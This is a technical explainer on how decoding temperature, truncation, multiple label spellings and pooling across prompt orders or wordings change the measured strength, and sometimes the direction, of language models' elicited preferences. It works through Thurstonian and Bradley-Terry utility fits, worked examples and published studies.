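# How sampling temperature and truncation affect measured preference strength in language models

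## How a model's choices are turned into a preference score

Researchers infer what a language model prefers from the choices it makes, a practice called preference elicitation. They describe two options, ask the model which it prefers, repeat the question several times and count the answers. If the model picks one option 16 times out of 20, they take the 80/20 split as evidence of preference strength. With enough comparisons, they can score every option on a common scale. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this for 23 models and 500 outcomes in *Utility Engineering*. In a related experiment, they concluded that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

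"Preference" here summarises a model's choices and does not imply that the model wants anything. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted preference scores for seven models, then gave them writing tasks framed as a contest. If the text won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Blind judges, themselves language models, favoured the text written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. A preference score therefore describes how a model answers a certain kind of question. The answers depend partly on the options and partly on the decoding settings, the rules that software uses to pick each piece of text from the model's computed probabilities.

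### From logits to a letter

A language model reads and writes text in tokens: words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt, it computes a raw score, the logit, for every token that could come next. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and the model computes fresh logits for the next position. As Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, explain, the variability comes in at the draw. Up to that point the same prompt gives the same probabilities, and after it the same prompt can give different text.

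When the answer is a single letter, the model's choice depends almost entirely on two logits. Suppose "A" has a logit of 2.0, "B" has a logit of 0.6, and all other tokens have negligible probability. Dividing the probability of A by that of B cancels the softmax denominator, so their ratio is $e^{1.4}$, or about 4 to 1, and the model answers "A" about 80% of the time. The natural logarithm of that ratio, called the log-odds, is the difference between the logits, 1.4.

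Several settings can alter the draw. The software divides every logit by the temperature, $T$, before applying softmax; a temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution, and one above 1 flattens it. Greedy decoding, the limit as $T$ goes to 0, always takes the most probable token. Top-p and top-k sampling are forms of truncation, which removes unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-p (or nucleus) sampling keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches $p$, while top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens. At $T = 1$ with no truncation, the software samples from the unmodified softmax probabilities.

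### One comparison in "Utility Engineering"

The main experiments of Mazeika and colleagues use 500 outcomes, each a short sentence about the state of the world, such as "You receive a kayak" or "You receive a horse". Others concern asteroid impacts, interest rates or citizenship for AIs in Japan. Each prompt presents two outcomes as Option A and Option B, with a question about which implied state of the world the model would prefer and an instruction to respond with only "A" or "B". This forced choice has no option for a tie or for "it depends".

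For most experiments, the researchers ran each prompt ten times at $T = 1$ in each order, swapping the outcomes between Option A and Option B. They did this to account for position bias, a tendency to pick an option for its place or label regardless of its content. Suppose the model picks the kayak nine times out of ten when it is Option A and seven times out of ten when it is Option B. Pooled over both orders, that is 16 out of 20, so the pair is recorded as an 80/20 split in favour of the kayak.

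Pooling has a more drastic effect on a model that answers "A" all twenty times. Each option is labelled "A" in ten of the trials, so the model picks the kayak ten times and the horse ten times, a 50/50 split. Mazeika and colleagues read this as indifference, since a model with no preference may settle on a default letter when forced to choose. On pairs without a clear winner, GPT-4o often leaned towards "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". They also show that utility models predict unseen choices markedly better when fitted to data averaged over both orders. This is a good argument for averaging but a weaker one for reading the default letter as indifference, because averaging would also improve the fit if position bias were a nuisance that only strong preferences overcome. Either way, the pooled 50/50 doesn't show whether the model gave the same letter every time or switched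 between the two.

Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 possible pairs, too many to ask about. The procedure therefore starts with a random selection of pairs in which every outcome appears equally often, and fits a first set of utilities. It then picks new pairs whose fitted utilities are close together and whose outcomes have had few comparisons, refits, and repeats. Smaller studies can ask about every pair. In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) asked GPT-5.1 about all 10,296 pairs of 144 teaching scenarios, five times in each order, for a total of 102,960 calls.

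### What the fitted number means

A utility model gives each option a number and predicts the choice splits from the differences. Mazeika and colleagues use a Thurstonian model, after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who proposed the underlying idea in 1927. It treats the utility of an option as a random quantity that varies from one occasion to the next. Each option $x$ has a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu_x$ and variance $\sigma_x^2$, and the model predicts that $x$ wins whenever its draw comes out above the draw for $y$. With independent draws, this gives

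$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $P(x \succ y)$ is the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The fitting program adjusts the means and variances until the predicted splits come as near as possible to the observed ones. The "utility" that a paper then reports for an option is the mean, $\mu$.

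If two options each have a variance of 0.5, the denominator is 1, and an 80/20 split corresponds to a gap of 0.84 between the means. If both variances rise to 2 and the gap stays the same, the predicted split drops to about 66/34. The gap between two means therefore measures preference strength only relative to the noise around them. A single utility also has no meaning by itself, because adding a constant to every $\mu$ leaves all the predictions unchanged, as does multiplying every $\mu$ and every $\sigma$ by the same positive factor.

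The main alternative is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which uses a logistic curve and has no separate variance for each option:

$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_x - u_y)}}$$

Here the difference between two utilities is the log-odds of the choice. A difference of 1 predicts a split of about 73/27, and an 80/20 split means a difference of $\ln 4$, about 1.39. The difference can also be multiplied by a scale parameter, κ, to convert it into log-odds; the formula above sets κ to 1. Developers use the same choice model to train reward models on human comparisons. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) uses a language model as the respondent instead of people, and has it choose between ways of running a hospital emergency department.

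The Bradley-Terry curve is softmax with two options. The probability of "A" divided by the combined probability of "A" and "B" equals the logistic function of the difference between their logits. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses this correspondence to treat the logits as an index of utility and the temperature as the scale of the random part of the choice. However, the logits are for the letters rather than the outcomes they label, so they also reflect position bias, which is another reason to ask in both orders.

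The choice between a Thurstonian and a Bradley-Terry model hardly matters for moderate splits, but it does matter near the extremes. Going from 80/20 to 99/1 multiplies the utility gap by about 2.8 in a Thurstonian model with equal variances and by about 3.3 in a Bradley-Terry model. So a statement that a language model prefers one thing "three times as strongly" as another depends partly on which of the two the researcher used.

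### Ranking, strength and coherence

The same set of answers can support claims about ranking, preference strength and coherence. The ranking depends only on which option wins each comparison, so a 51/49 split counts the same as a 99/1 split. Preference strength is how lopsided the split is, which studies may report as a percentage, as log-odds or as a gap between utilities. Coherence is how consistent the choices are with one another across many pairs.

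Studies in this field most often measure coherence with two statistics. One is the frequency of cycles, in which a model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$. Mazeika and colleagues found that the probability of a cycle fell below 1% in the largest models they tested. The other is held-out accuracy, which is how often utilities fitted on some of the pairs correctly predict the winner in the rest. Zhou and Ackerman report a mean of 94.4% over 28 such fits. This statistic checks only which option wins, so a predicted 95/5 split counts as a success even if the observed split was 55/45.

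A model can have a coherent ranking and hold it weakly. Wasson and colleagues gave five models pairs of short scenes, each showing a violation of one of seven moral principles, and asked which was morally worse. They then tested each set of 21 choice probabilities against two standards. A set meets the looser standard if the model's choices agree with a single ranking of the principles at least half the time on every pair. The stricter standard requires agreement at least nine tenths of the time. Of 60 sets, 36 met the looser standard and 8 met the stricter one. DeepSeek V3.2 met the looser standard in 9 of its 12 sets and the stricter one in none.

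A model can have strong preferences on every pair that no utility function can represent. For example, it might pick $x$ over $y$, $y$ over $z$, and $z$ over $x$, each 95% of the time. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of film preferences, therefore reports whether a model repeats its answer to the same comparison, how often its choices form cycles, and how well Bradley-Terry scores predict pairs left out of the fit.

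### Where the decoding setting comes in

All of these quantities are calculated from the sampled letters, and the decoding setting affects which letters are sampled. Neither the Thurstonian nor the Bradley-Terry formula, as researchers usually fit them, has a term for temperature or truncation, so if a setting makes "A" more frequent, the more lopsided split produces a larger fitted utility gap. With the logits of 2.0 and 0.6 from the earlier example, sampling at $T = 1$ gives roughly 80/20 in that order of presentation, while greedy decoding gives 100/0. Mazeika and colleagues checked how much their fitted means changed with temperature, but most studies that borrow the design choose a setting without making this check, and the setting varies between studies.

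Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, reused the forced-choice design, with ten trials in each order, to test whether models respond sensibly when one option gets gradually better or worse. They ran every trial at $T = 0$ and combined the twenty answers into a "win probability". With greedy decoding, repeated trials in the same order seldom give different answers, so for a model that answers without reasoning first, the win probability will mostly be 0, 1/2 or 1. A value of 1/2 then means that the model chose the same letter in both orders. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, a benchmark of cultural values, also ran twenty models at $T = 0$, with 30 or 50 runs per question, but kept the options in one fixed order.

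Wasson and colleagues labelled the options "1" and "2", read each label's probability from the model's first-token distribution instead of sampling answers, and rescaled the two probabilities to add up to one. When they used a developer's API, they set the temperature to 1 so that the returned values would match the unscaled distribution. The two labels together held at least 98% of the returned probability on average in every model, so rescaling changed their values only slightly. The method gives an exact split without repeated queries, but it needs access to token probabilities, which ruled out Anthropic's Claude, and the researchers had to switch reasoning off.

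A single study can use more than one method. In *Reading Too Much into Context*, Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) took ten samples per prompt to estimate how often models choose the less cautious of two actions. For their other tasks, which include picking a product and judging factual claims, they took the probabilities the model assigns to the answer labels "(A)" and "(B)" and rescaled them to add up to one.

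Researchers also defend opposite settings for similar reasons. Autenrieth kept GPT-5.1 at its default temperature of 1 to capture the model's typical behaviour. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of the values models state and those their choices reveal, used a temperature of 0 and a top-p of 0.01, on the grounds that deterministic answers reflect "genuine model propensities" rather than sampling noise. Researchers can't choose these settings for some recent models. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5 return an error if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but the default.

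## What temperature does to a one-token choice

Temperature has its simplest effect when a model answers one prompt, with the options in a fixed order, by producing a single token. Let $z_A$ and $z_B$ be the logits of the two answer letters. With both logits divided by $T$, the ratio of the two probabilities is

$$\frac{p_A(T)}{p_B(T)} = \frac{e^{z_A/T}}{e^{z_B/T}} = e^{(z_A - z_B)/T}$$

Taking logarithms gives

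$$\ln\frac{p_A(T)}{p_B(T)} = \frac{z_A - z_B}{T}$$

The log-odds at temperature $T$ are therefore the log-odds at $T = 1$ divided by $T$. Dividing by a positive number can't change the sign, so the same option is more likely at every temperature, but the margin changes. Halving the temperature doubles the log-odds, which squares the odds, so 4 to 1 becomes 16 to 1. Doubling the temperature takes the square root of the odds, so 4 to 1 becomes 2 to 1. The table applies the formula to one comparison that splits 60/40 at $T = 1$ and another that splits 80/20.

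| | T = 0.25 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First comparison: split | 83.5/16.5 | 69.2/30.8 | 60/40 | 55.1/44.9 |
| First comparison: log-odds | 1.62 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Second comparison: split | 99.6/0.4 | 94.1/5.9 | 80/20 | 66.7/33.3 |
| Second comparison: log-odds | 5.55 | 2.77 | 1.39 | 0.69 |

In log-odds, the second preference is about 3.4 times as strong as the first at every temperature. But the gap between the two winning shares changes with temperature. It is 12 percentage points at $T = 2$, 20 at $T = 1$, 25 at $T = 0.5$ and 16 at $T = 0.25$. So if a study reports strength as a percentage, even the comparison between two preferences depends on the temperature.

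The textbook *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) traces the term "temperature" to the Boltzmann distribution from physics, in which temperature controls the "randomness" of a system.

In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested three open-weight models at temperatures from 0.25 upwards, with truncation switched off. The models replied with a single letter in a game where one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. As the formula predicts, higher temperatures pushed the choices on each version of the prompt towards 50/50.

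A large enough logit gap hides the effect of temperature. In a second task, Foster told the models to choose one letter with a stated probability, such as 1/3, and otherwise the other letter. When the two probabilities were unequal, Google's Gemma 4 31B chose the letter with the higher stated probability in all 23,040 of its immediate answers, across six temperatures between 0.25 and 1.5. A logit gap of 15 would produce this result, since it gives odds of about 22,000 to 1 even at $T = 1.5$.

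### Other tokens and other spellings

The formula describes only the ratio of "A" to "B", but the rest of the vocabulary gains probability as the temperature rises. Suppose "A" and "B" have logits of 2.0 and 0.6, as in the earlier example, and 100,000 other tokens each have a logit of −20. At $T = 1$, the other tokens together have about 0.002% of the probability. At $T = 1.5$ they have 3%, and at $T = 2$ they have more than half.

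Foster's models showed a similar pattern. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B gave a valid letter in 99.6% of its game replies at $T = 1$, 97.0% at $T = 1.25$ and 85.4% at $T = 1.5$. Gemma 4 still gave one in 99.8% of replies at $T = 1.5$ and 87.0% at $T = 2$. If researchers discard the invalid replies, the split among the remaining answers still follows the formula. If they count each invalid reply as a tie, the measured split moves closer to 50/50 than the formula predicts.

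A label can also have more than one spelling. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Joy Buchanan and Joshua Foster list seven tokens in the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3.1 that read as "A" once spaces and capitals are ignored, and eight that read as "B". They add up the probabilities of each label's spellings, so the totals no longer follow the formula exactly. If "A" has two equally likely spellings and "B" has one, the log-odds are $(z_A - z_B)/T + \ln 2$, and temperature does not divide the $\ln 2$ (about 0.69). In a close comparison, this extra term can change which label wins, as can pooling several prompts or letting the model write a longer answer.

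### Temperature as the size of the noise

Buchanan and Foster show that softmax sampling is exactly a random utility model, the class of models to which Thurstone's belongs. Each option has a fixed value plus random noise, and the highest total wins. For a language model the fixed part is the logit:

$$U_i = z_i + T\varepsilon_i$$

Here $\varepsilon_i$ is a random shock drawn independently for each token from the standard Gumbel distribution, which is bell-shaped with a longer tail on the right. Temperature multiplies the shock and so sets the size of the noise.

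Their proof starts from the fact that a Gumbel shock falls below a value $x$ with probability $\exp(-e^{-x})$. Hold the shock of token $i$ at some value $\varepsilon$. Token $i$ then beats token $j$ if the shock of $j$ is below $(z_i - z_j)/T + \varepsilon$. Because the shocks are independent, the probability that $i$ beats every rival is the product of the separate probabilities. Averaging this product over all possible values of $\varepsilon$ gives an integral, which the substitution $t = e^{-\varepsilon}$ reduces to

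$$\int_0^\infty e^{-Kt}\,dt = \frac{1}{K}, \qquad K = \sum_j e^{(z_j - z_i)/T}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, including $i$ itself. Multiplying the top and bottom of $1/K$ by $e^{z_i/T}$ turns it into the softmax probability of token $i$ at temperature $T$.

With two options, only the difference between their shocks matters, and it has a standard deviation of about $1.8T$. In the example with logits of 2.0 and 0.6, the gap is 1.4. At $T = 1$, the standard deviation is 1.8, and the option with the lower logit is chosen about 20% of the time. At $T = 0.5$, the standard deviation is 0.9, and that option is chosen about 6% of the time. The user sets the size of this noise by choosing $T$, whereas in Thurstone's model the researcher has to estimate it from the choices.

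The equivalence holds for any set of logits, including those of a model that always favours the first letter, so it is no evidence that a model has stable preferences. For that, Buchanan and Foster need an assumption about how logits relate to the content of the options:

$$z_i = \kappa V_i + \zeta$$

$V_i$ is the utility of the option that token $i$ labels, κ is the scale parameter, and ζ is a constant that may differ between prompts but is the same for every token within one. The assumption is that κ stays the same from prompt to prompt. Putting this into the formula for the log-odds removes ζ and leaves

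$$\ln\frac{p_A(T)}{p_B(T)} = \frac{\kappa}{T}\,(V_A - V_B)$$

### Why choices reveal only κ/T

Answers collected at a single temperature determine only the ratio κ/T, no matter how many there are. Suppose one model would split 94/6 at $T = 1$ but is sampled at $T = 2$, while another would split 67/33 at $T = 1$ but is sampled at $T = 0.5$. Both produce an 80/20 split, so their answers alone can't show that the first preference is four times as strong as the second in log-odds.

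The equation above is a case of the conditional logit model, which McFadden (1972) developed for human choices in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*. Researchers who study people can't observe the utilities or the noise, so they have to infer both from what people choose. Bierlaire, in *Note on the scale parameter*, shows that the data identify only the product of the scale parameter and each coefficient in the utility function, which is why researchers usually set the scale to 1. Bierlaire points out that the scale still matters when someone applies the fitted model in a particular setting. For a language model, a researcher who fitted utilities at $T = 1$ must double them to predict the splits at $T = 0.5$.

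The scale can also differ between people. Hess and Train (2017) call this scale heterogeneity, meaning that factors outside the model affect some people's choices more than others', and the people most affected have smaller coefficients on everything in the model. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* discusses the argument that many apparent differences in taste between consumers are differences in scale, where some consumers choose more randomly and all their coefficients shrink together. Sampling one language model at two temperatures is a pure case of this, because only the amount of noise changes while the tastes stay the same.

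Normalising the scale can mislead readers who forget it was done. *Scale heterogeneity and its implications for discrete choice analysis* (Davis, Kragt and Burton, 2020) uses data from two choice experiments to show that the reported parameters change with arbitrary normalisation decisions. The equivalent mistake with language models is to fit one Bradley-Terry model to answers at $T = 0.5$ and another to answers at $T = 1$, then interpret the first model's larger utilities as stronger preferences.

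### Recovering κ

Researchers who set the temperature can recover κ by multiplying the fitted coefficient by $T$. If choices at $T = 0.5$ give a coefficient of 0.8, κ is 0.4. The correction is valid only if the software applied that temperature and did not truncate the distribution. Researchers cannot make this correction when a provider does not disclose the temperature.

The number also needs a unit. Buchanan and Foster asked models to choose between two investment portfolios, each with an expected return $r$ and a standard deviation $s$, both in per cent. They assumed the utility function

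$$V = r - \beta\,(s^2 + r^2)$$

where β measures risk aversion. At β = 0 only the expected return matters, and a larger β means a heavier penalty for risk. Because the coefficient on $r$ is 1, utility is in percentage points of return, and κ is the number of logits that one such point is worth. "You receive a kayak" comes with no natural unit of this kind. For outcomes like that, researchers can correct for temperature but can't separate κ from the size of the utilities.

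For the seven open-weight models, Buchanan and Foster read the logits of the two labels directly, so temperature did not affect the estimates. They presented 680 pairs of portfolios in both orders, took half the difference between the two logit gaps to cancel position bias, and regressed the result on the differences in return and in $s^2 + r^2$. For the five proprietary models, they had only choices to use for this purpose. They presented 400 pairs to those models in both orders, generally with 20 queries per presentation, at $T = 1$ and without truncation.

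| Model | Estimated from | κ | Risk aversion, β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | Logits | 1.482 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Choices | 1.044 | 0.004 |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | Logits | 0.632 | 0.003 |
| GPT-4o mini | Choices | 0.488 | 0.004 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Choices | 0.393 | 0.004 |
| GPT-4o | Choices | 0.381 | 0.007 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | Logits | 0.311 | 0.003 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | Choices | 0.284 | 0.005 |
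| Gemma 2 (9B) | Logits | 0.249 | 0.008 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | Logits | 0.162 | 0.005 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | Logits | 0.098 | 0.011 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | Logits | 0.039 | 0.009 |

All twelve models are risk averse. Across them, β varies by a factor of nearly four and the scale by a factor of 38. A researcher would have to sample Gemma 4 at about $T = 38$ to make its choices as weakly related to utility as those of Llama 3.1 (8B) at $T = 1$. Foster's models stopped giving usable answers at far lower temperatures. Differences between models at a single temperature can therefore be much larger than those an ordinary change in temperature produces.

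The fitted values imply that Gemma 4 and Llama 3.1 (8B) both prefer a portfolio with a 12% return and a 20% standard deviation to one with a 5% return and a 10% standard deviation. At $T = 1$, after correction for position bias, the log-odds of choosing the higher-return portfolio are 7.6 for Gemma 4, a probability of 99.95%, and 0.12 for Llama 3.1 (8B), a probability of 53%.

### Ratios and indifference points

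Some measures do not depend on temperature, so they need no correction. In the portfolio task, the coefficient on expected return is κ/T and the coefficient on $s^2 + r^2$ is −κβ/T. Dividing the second by the first and changing the sign gives β, because κ and $T$ both cancel. Temperature also cancels in any other ratio of two utility differences, as long as changing it multiplies both by the same factor.

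Temperature does not move an indifference point either. Suppose a safe portfolio offers a 5% return with a 10% standard deviation, and a riskier one has a standard deviation of 20%. With the fitted values of β, the riskier return at which a model splits 50/50 is about 6.4% for Gemma 4 and 8.1% for Llama 3.1 (8B). At that return the two utilities are equal, so the log-odds are 0 and dividing them by any temperature leaves them at 0. The size of a split does not by itself show how a model trades risk against return, since Llama 3.1 (8B) requires more compensation for risk even though its split on the earlier pair was close to even.

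Buchanan and Foster suggest checking this by repeating the estimation at other fixed temperatures to see whether β stays the same and whether κ does too after multiplying back by the temperature. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), an early study of GPT, reports that average preference parameters did not change significantly with temperature, although the spread of some grew.

A measure that cancels out the temperature can still depend on the wording of the prompt. Buchanan and Foster repeated their estimates for open-weight models with two other wordings. For Llama 3.1 (8B), β was 0.0091 with the original wording, 0.0058 with a more neutral one and 0.0002 with a compact table, which would make the same model either clearly risk averse or almost indifferent to risk. Ministral's β fell from 0.011 to 0.004 with both alternatives, while Gemma 4's stayed between 0.0044 and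 0.0050.

They also replaced their chosen pairs of portfolios with a random selection. β changed by at most 12%, but κ rose for all seven models, by between 7% and 47%, which fits poorly with the assumption that κ is constant across prompts. The original pairs tended to have large differences in return and risk, so one possible explanation is that logit gaps grow more slowly than utility gaps when the options are far apart. If so, κ depends partly on which questions are chosen.

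Mazeika and colleagues use measures of the same type in *Utility Engineering*. To study how models value delayed rewards, they offered models a choice between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they fitted a logistic curve to the choices and found the sum at which the model was indifferent. In the one-token case, a lower temperature makes this curve steeper without moving its midpoint.

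Their exchange rates between lives rest on a ratio. For each good $X$, such as lives in a particular country, they fit the utility of $N$ units as

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

and then find the quantities of two goods that have equal utility. If a change of temperature multiplies every utility by the same factor, it multiplies $a_X$ and $b_X$ by that factor for every good, and the quantities that match stay the same. The ten-to-one rate between American and Japanese lives could therefore survive a change of temperature that altered every split behind it.

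With a Thurstonian model, which Mazeika and colleagues use, the cancellation is only approximate, because temperature divides log-odds and Thurstonian utilities are not log-odds. For the earlier comparisons that split 60/40 and 80/20 at $T = 1$, the larger Thurstonian gap, assuming equal variances, is 3.3 times the smaller one at $T = 1$, 3.1 times at $T = 0.5$ and 2.7 times at $T = 0.25$. Under a Bradley-Terry model the ratio is 3.4 at all three temperatures. Colder sampling therefore compresses large Thurstonian gaps relative to small ones, which could shift an exchange rate that depends on utilities far apart. A direct comparison at the point of indifference avoids this problem because a 50/50 split means a gap of zero under both models.

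### Centring and standardising utilities

Before comparing fitted utilities, researchers often centre them by subtracting the mean, which leaves the differences between utilities unchanged. Standardising also divides the centred utilities by their standard deviation, which removes the common factor κ/T.

Suppose a Bradley-Terry model fitted to a language model's choices at $T = 1$ gives three outcomes centred utilities of 1.5, 0.5 and −2. At $T = 0.5$ they become 3, 1 and −4. Standardising turns both sets into 1.02, 0.34 and −1.36, which removes the effect of temperature. But it also gives the same scores to a second language model with utilities of 0.3, 0.1 and −0.4 at $T = 1$, even though at that temperature the first model chooses the best outcome over the worst 97% of the time and the second only 67% of the time.

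*The BCHOICE Procedure*, a manual for SAS statistics software, explains that coefficients in a choice model measure the effect of each variable relative to the standard deviation of the factors that the researcher can't observe. A Bradley-Terry model fixes the amount of noise, so the spread of its fitted utilities shows how far apart the options are compared with that noise. Standardising divides the utilities by their spread, which discards this information and leaves only the order of the options and the relative distances between them.

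Correlations also fail to detect a uniform change in preference strength. To test whether utilities survive changes of language, punctuation or option labels, Mazeika and colleagues aligned the means of the fitted utilities and calculated Pearson correlations between the versions. Multiplying all the utilities in one set by a positive number does not change a Pearson correlation, so two sets can have a correlation of 1 even if every preference in one is five times as strong as in the other. A high correlation is therefore good evidence that relative utilities are stable, but no evidence that preference strength is.

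A Thurstonian fit can record the effect of temperature in its variances. If a program rescales the means to a standard deviation of 1, halving $T$ roughly halves the fitted $\sigma$ of each option. Readers therefore need the values of $\sigma$ as well as the means to reconstruct the splits, and they also need the temperature to compare the result with another study.

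## When changing the temperature changes which option wins

Changing the temperature can't change which option wins when a model answers one prompt with one token, because it doesn't change how the tokens rank. But most published choice splits combine several probabilities. They may add the probabilities of different spellings of a label, average over wordings or over both orders of the options, or count answers that follow different opening sentences. Temperature acts on each probability before they are combined, so changing it can change which option wins.

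### Several spellings of one label

As a calculation with invented numbers, suppose a model can write the label A as two different tokens, with and without a leading space, each with probability 0.3 at $T = 1$. It can write B in only one way, with probability 0.4. At $T = 1$ the label A wins 60/40. Greedy decoding always gives B, because B's one token is the most probable. Between these settings, the odds are

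$$\frac{p_A(T)}{p_B(T)} = 2\left(\frac{0.3}{0.4}\right)^{1/T}$$

and they equal 1 at $T = \ln(4/3)/\ln 2$, or about 0.415. At $T = 0.5$ A still leads 53/47, while at $T = 0.25$ B leads 61/39.

Buchanan and Foster give the logit that a single token would need to match the combined probability of a label's spellings:

$$T \ln \sum_r e^{z_r/T}$$

where the sum runs over the spellings $r$. This "grouped" logit depends on the temperature. If the logits in the example are the logarithms of the probabilities, A's grouped logit is −0.51 at $T = 1$ and falls towards −1.20 as $T$ approaches 0, passing B's constant −0.92 on the way.

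With two equally likely spellings of A and one of B, the winner can reverse like this only if B's logit is higher than each A spelling's, but by less than $\ln 2$. The reversal also depends on how A's probability is split between its spellings. If one spelling had a probability of 0.59 and the other 0.01, A would win at every temperature.

### Several wordings pooled together

Averaging over several wordings of a question makes a result less dependent on any one of them, but it also allows temperature to change which option wins. For example, if the log-odds of choosing a kayak over a horse are 5, −1 and −1 under three wordings, then at $T = 1$ the model chooses the kayak 99% of the time under the first wording and 27% under each of the others. The kayak's mean share is 51% at $T = 1$, 41% at $T = 0.5$ and 33% as $T$ approaches 0. The horse wins below about $T = 0.92$, so even a small reduction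 from the default of 1 can reverse the result.

Near zero, each wording gives an all-or-nothing answer, and the pooled share simply counts the wordings that favour the kayak, one out of three. At high temperatures, a choice with log-odds $x$ has a share of approximately

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{x}{4T}$$

so the kayak wins if its average log-odds are positive. Here they average +1. Raising the temperature therefore moves the method from a majority vote among wordings towards an average of their log-odds.

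Averaging the log-odds directly would give the same winner at every temperature, since temperature divides them all by the same number. But the one extreme wording would always outweigh the other two. A researcher has to decide whether a strong preference under one wording should count for more than two weak preferences the other way. With pooled shares, the answer depends on the temperature setting.

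### Both orders pooled together

When a study pools exactly two presentations in equal numbers, as it does when it swaps the options, the winner is safe. Let $a$ be the log-odds of choosing the kayak when it is Option A, and $b$ the log-odds of choosing it when it is Option B. With σ as the logistic function, the pooled share is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\sigma\!\left(\frac{a}{T}\right) + \sigma\!\left(\frac{b}{T}\right)\right]$$

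This is above one half when $\sigma(a/T) > 1 - \sigma(b/T)$. Because $1 - \sigma(x) = \sigma(-x)$, the condition becomes $\sigma(a/T) > \sigma(-b/T)$. The logistic function is increasing, so this holds exactly when $a > -b$, or $a + b > 0$. That condition doesn't depend on $T$, so the same option wins at any temperature above 0. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for correcting language models that judge pairs of texts, proves the equivalent result for a model with a fixed position bias.

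The size of the pooled preference is not protected in this way. Suppose the log-odds of choosing the kayak are 3 when it is Option A and −1 when it is Option B. These values combine a preference of 1 for the kayak with a position bias of 2 towards the letter A. The table compares the kayak's calculated share with that of an option in another pair, which has log-odds of 0.5 in both orders and so no position bias.

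| Log-odds in the two orders | T = 0.25 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and −1 | 50.9% | 55.8% | 61.1% | 59.8% |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 88.1% | 73.1% | 62.2% | 56.2% |

Cooling from $T = 1$ to $T = 0.25$ makes the preference for the kayak look weaker, even though the model becomes more decisive in each order. The kayak's share rises from 95% to almost 100% when it is Option A and falls from 27% to 2% when it is Option B, so its average share falls close to one half. The preference without position bias looks slightly stronger than the kayak preference at $T = 1$ but weaker at $T = 2$. Changing the temperature could therefore reverse which of two preferences a study ranks as stronger, even if the same option leads in each pair at both temperatures.

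*OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much averaging over both response orders weakens the apparent preferences of language models that judge other models' responses. Let $D$ be how often a judge picks the first response minus how often it picks the second when the two are equally good. For responses of nearly equal quality, averaging multiplies the judge's sensitivity to quality, measured in log-odds, by $1 - D^2$. A judge that picks the first of two equally good responses 90% of the time has a $D$ of 0.8, so its measured sensitivity is 36% of the true value.

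To test the formula, they estimated each judge's position bias on 594 prompts, then fitted its sensitivity on 198 others, with and without a correction for position. Among the 15 judges for which they could calculate a ratio, the observed and predicted reductions correlated at 0.99 on a logarithmic scale. The correction raised Llama-4-Scout's fitted sensitivity from 0.36 to 0.67.

Temperature enters this formula through $D$, which grows as temperature falls. With a position bias of 2 in log-odds, $1 - D^2$ is 0.42 at $T = 1$ and 0.07 at $T = 0.5$. Halving the temperature doubles the underlying preference in log-odds, but $1 - D^2$ falls about sixfold, so the pooled preference weakens. For nearly equal options, cooling strengthens the pooled preference if the model picks its favoured position less than about 82% of the time, and weakens it above that.

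Many models are already above that level at $T = 1$. Buchanan and Foster gave twelve models pairs of identical portfolios and calculated an index for each model. The index is 1 if the model splits evenly between the letters and 0 if it always gives the same one, and an 82/18 split corresponds to about 0.35. Ten of the twelve models had averages below 0.3, including GPT-4o at 0.009 and Qwen 3 (14B) at 0.001. The exceptions were Gemma 2 at 0.797 and Llama 3.1 (8B) at 0.836.

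The bias also varies with the task. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports that language models choosing between two texts picked the first one anywhere from 11% to 92% of the time across 27 runs.

### Does "always pick A" express indifference?

Mazeika and colleagues interpret a repeated letter as indifference, and they support this with GPT-4o's choices between money and a car. Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it chose the car in both. They conclude that GPT-4o answers "A" in both orders when it has no strong opinion.

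A fixed position bias would produce the same pattern. Suppose the log-odds of choosing the money over the car, apart from any position bias, rise steadily with the sum. At a low enough temperature, the model picks its preferred option in both orders if the preference, in log-odds, is stronger than its bias towards "A". If the preference is weaker, the model answers "A" twice. This happens over a range of sums, and the model is truly indifferent at only one of them. Answering "A" twice therefore puts an upper limit on the strength of the preference but does not show that it is zero.

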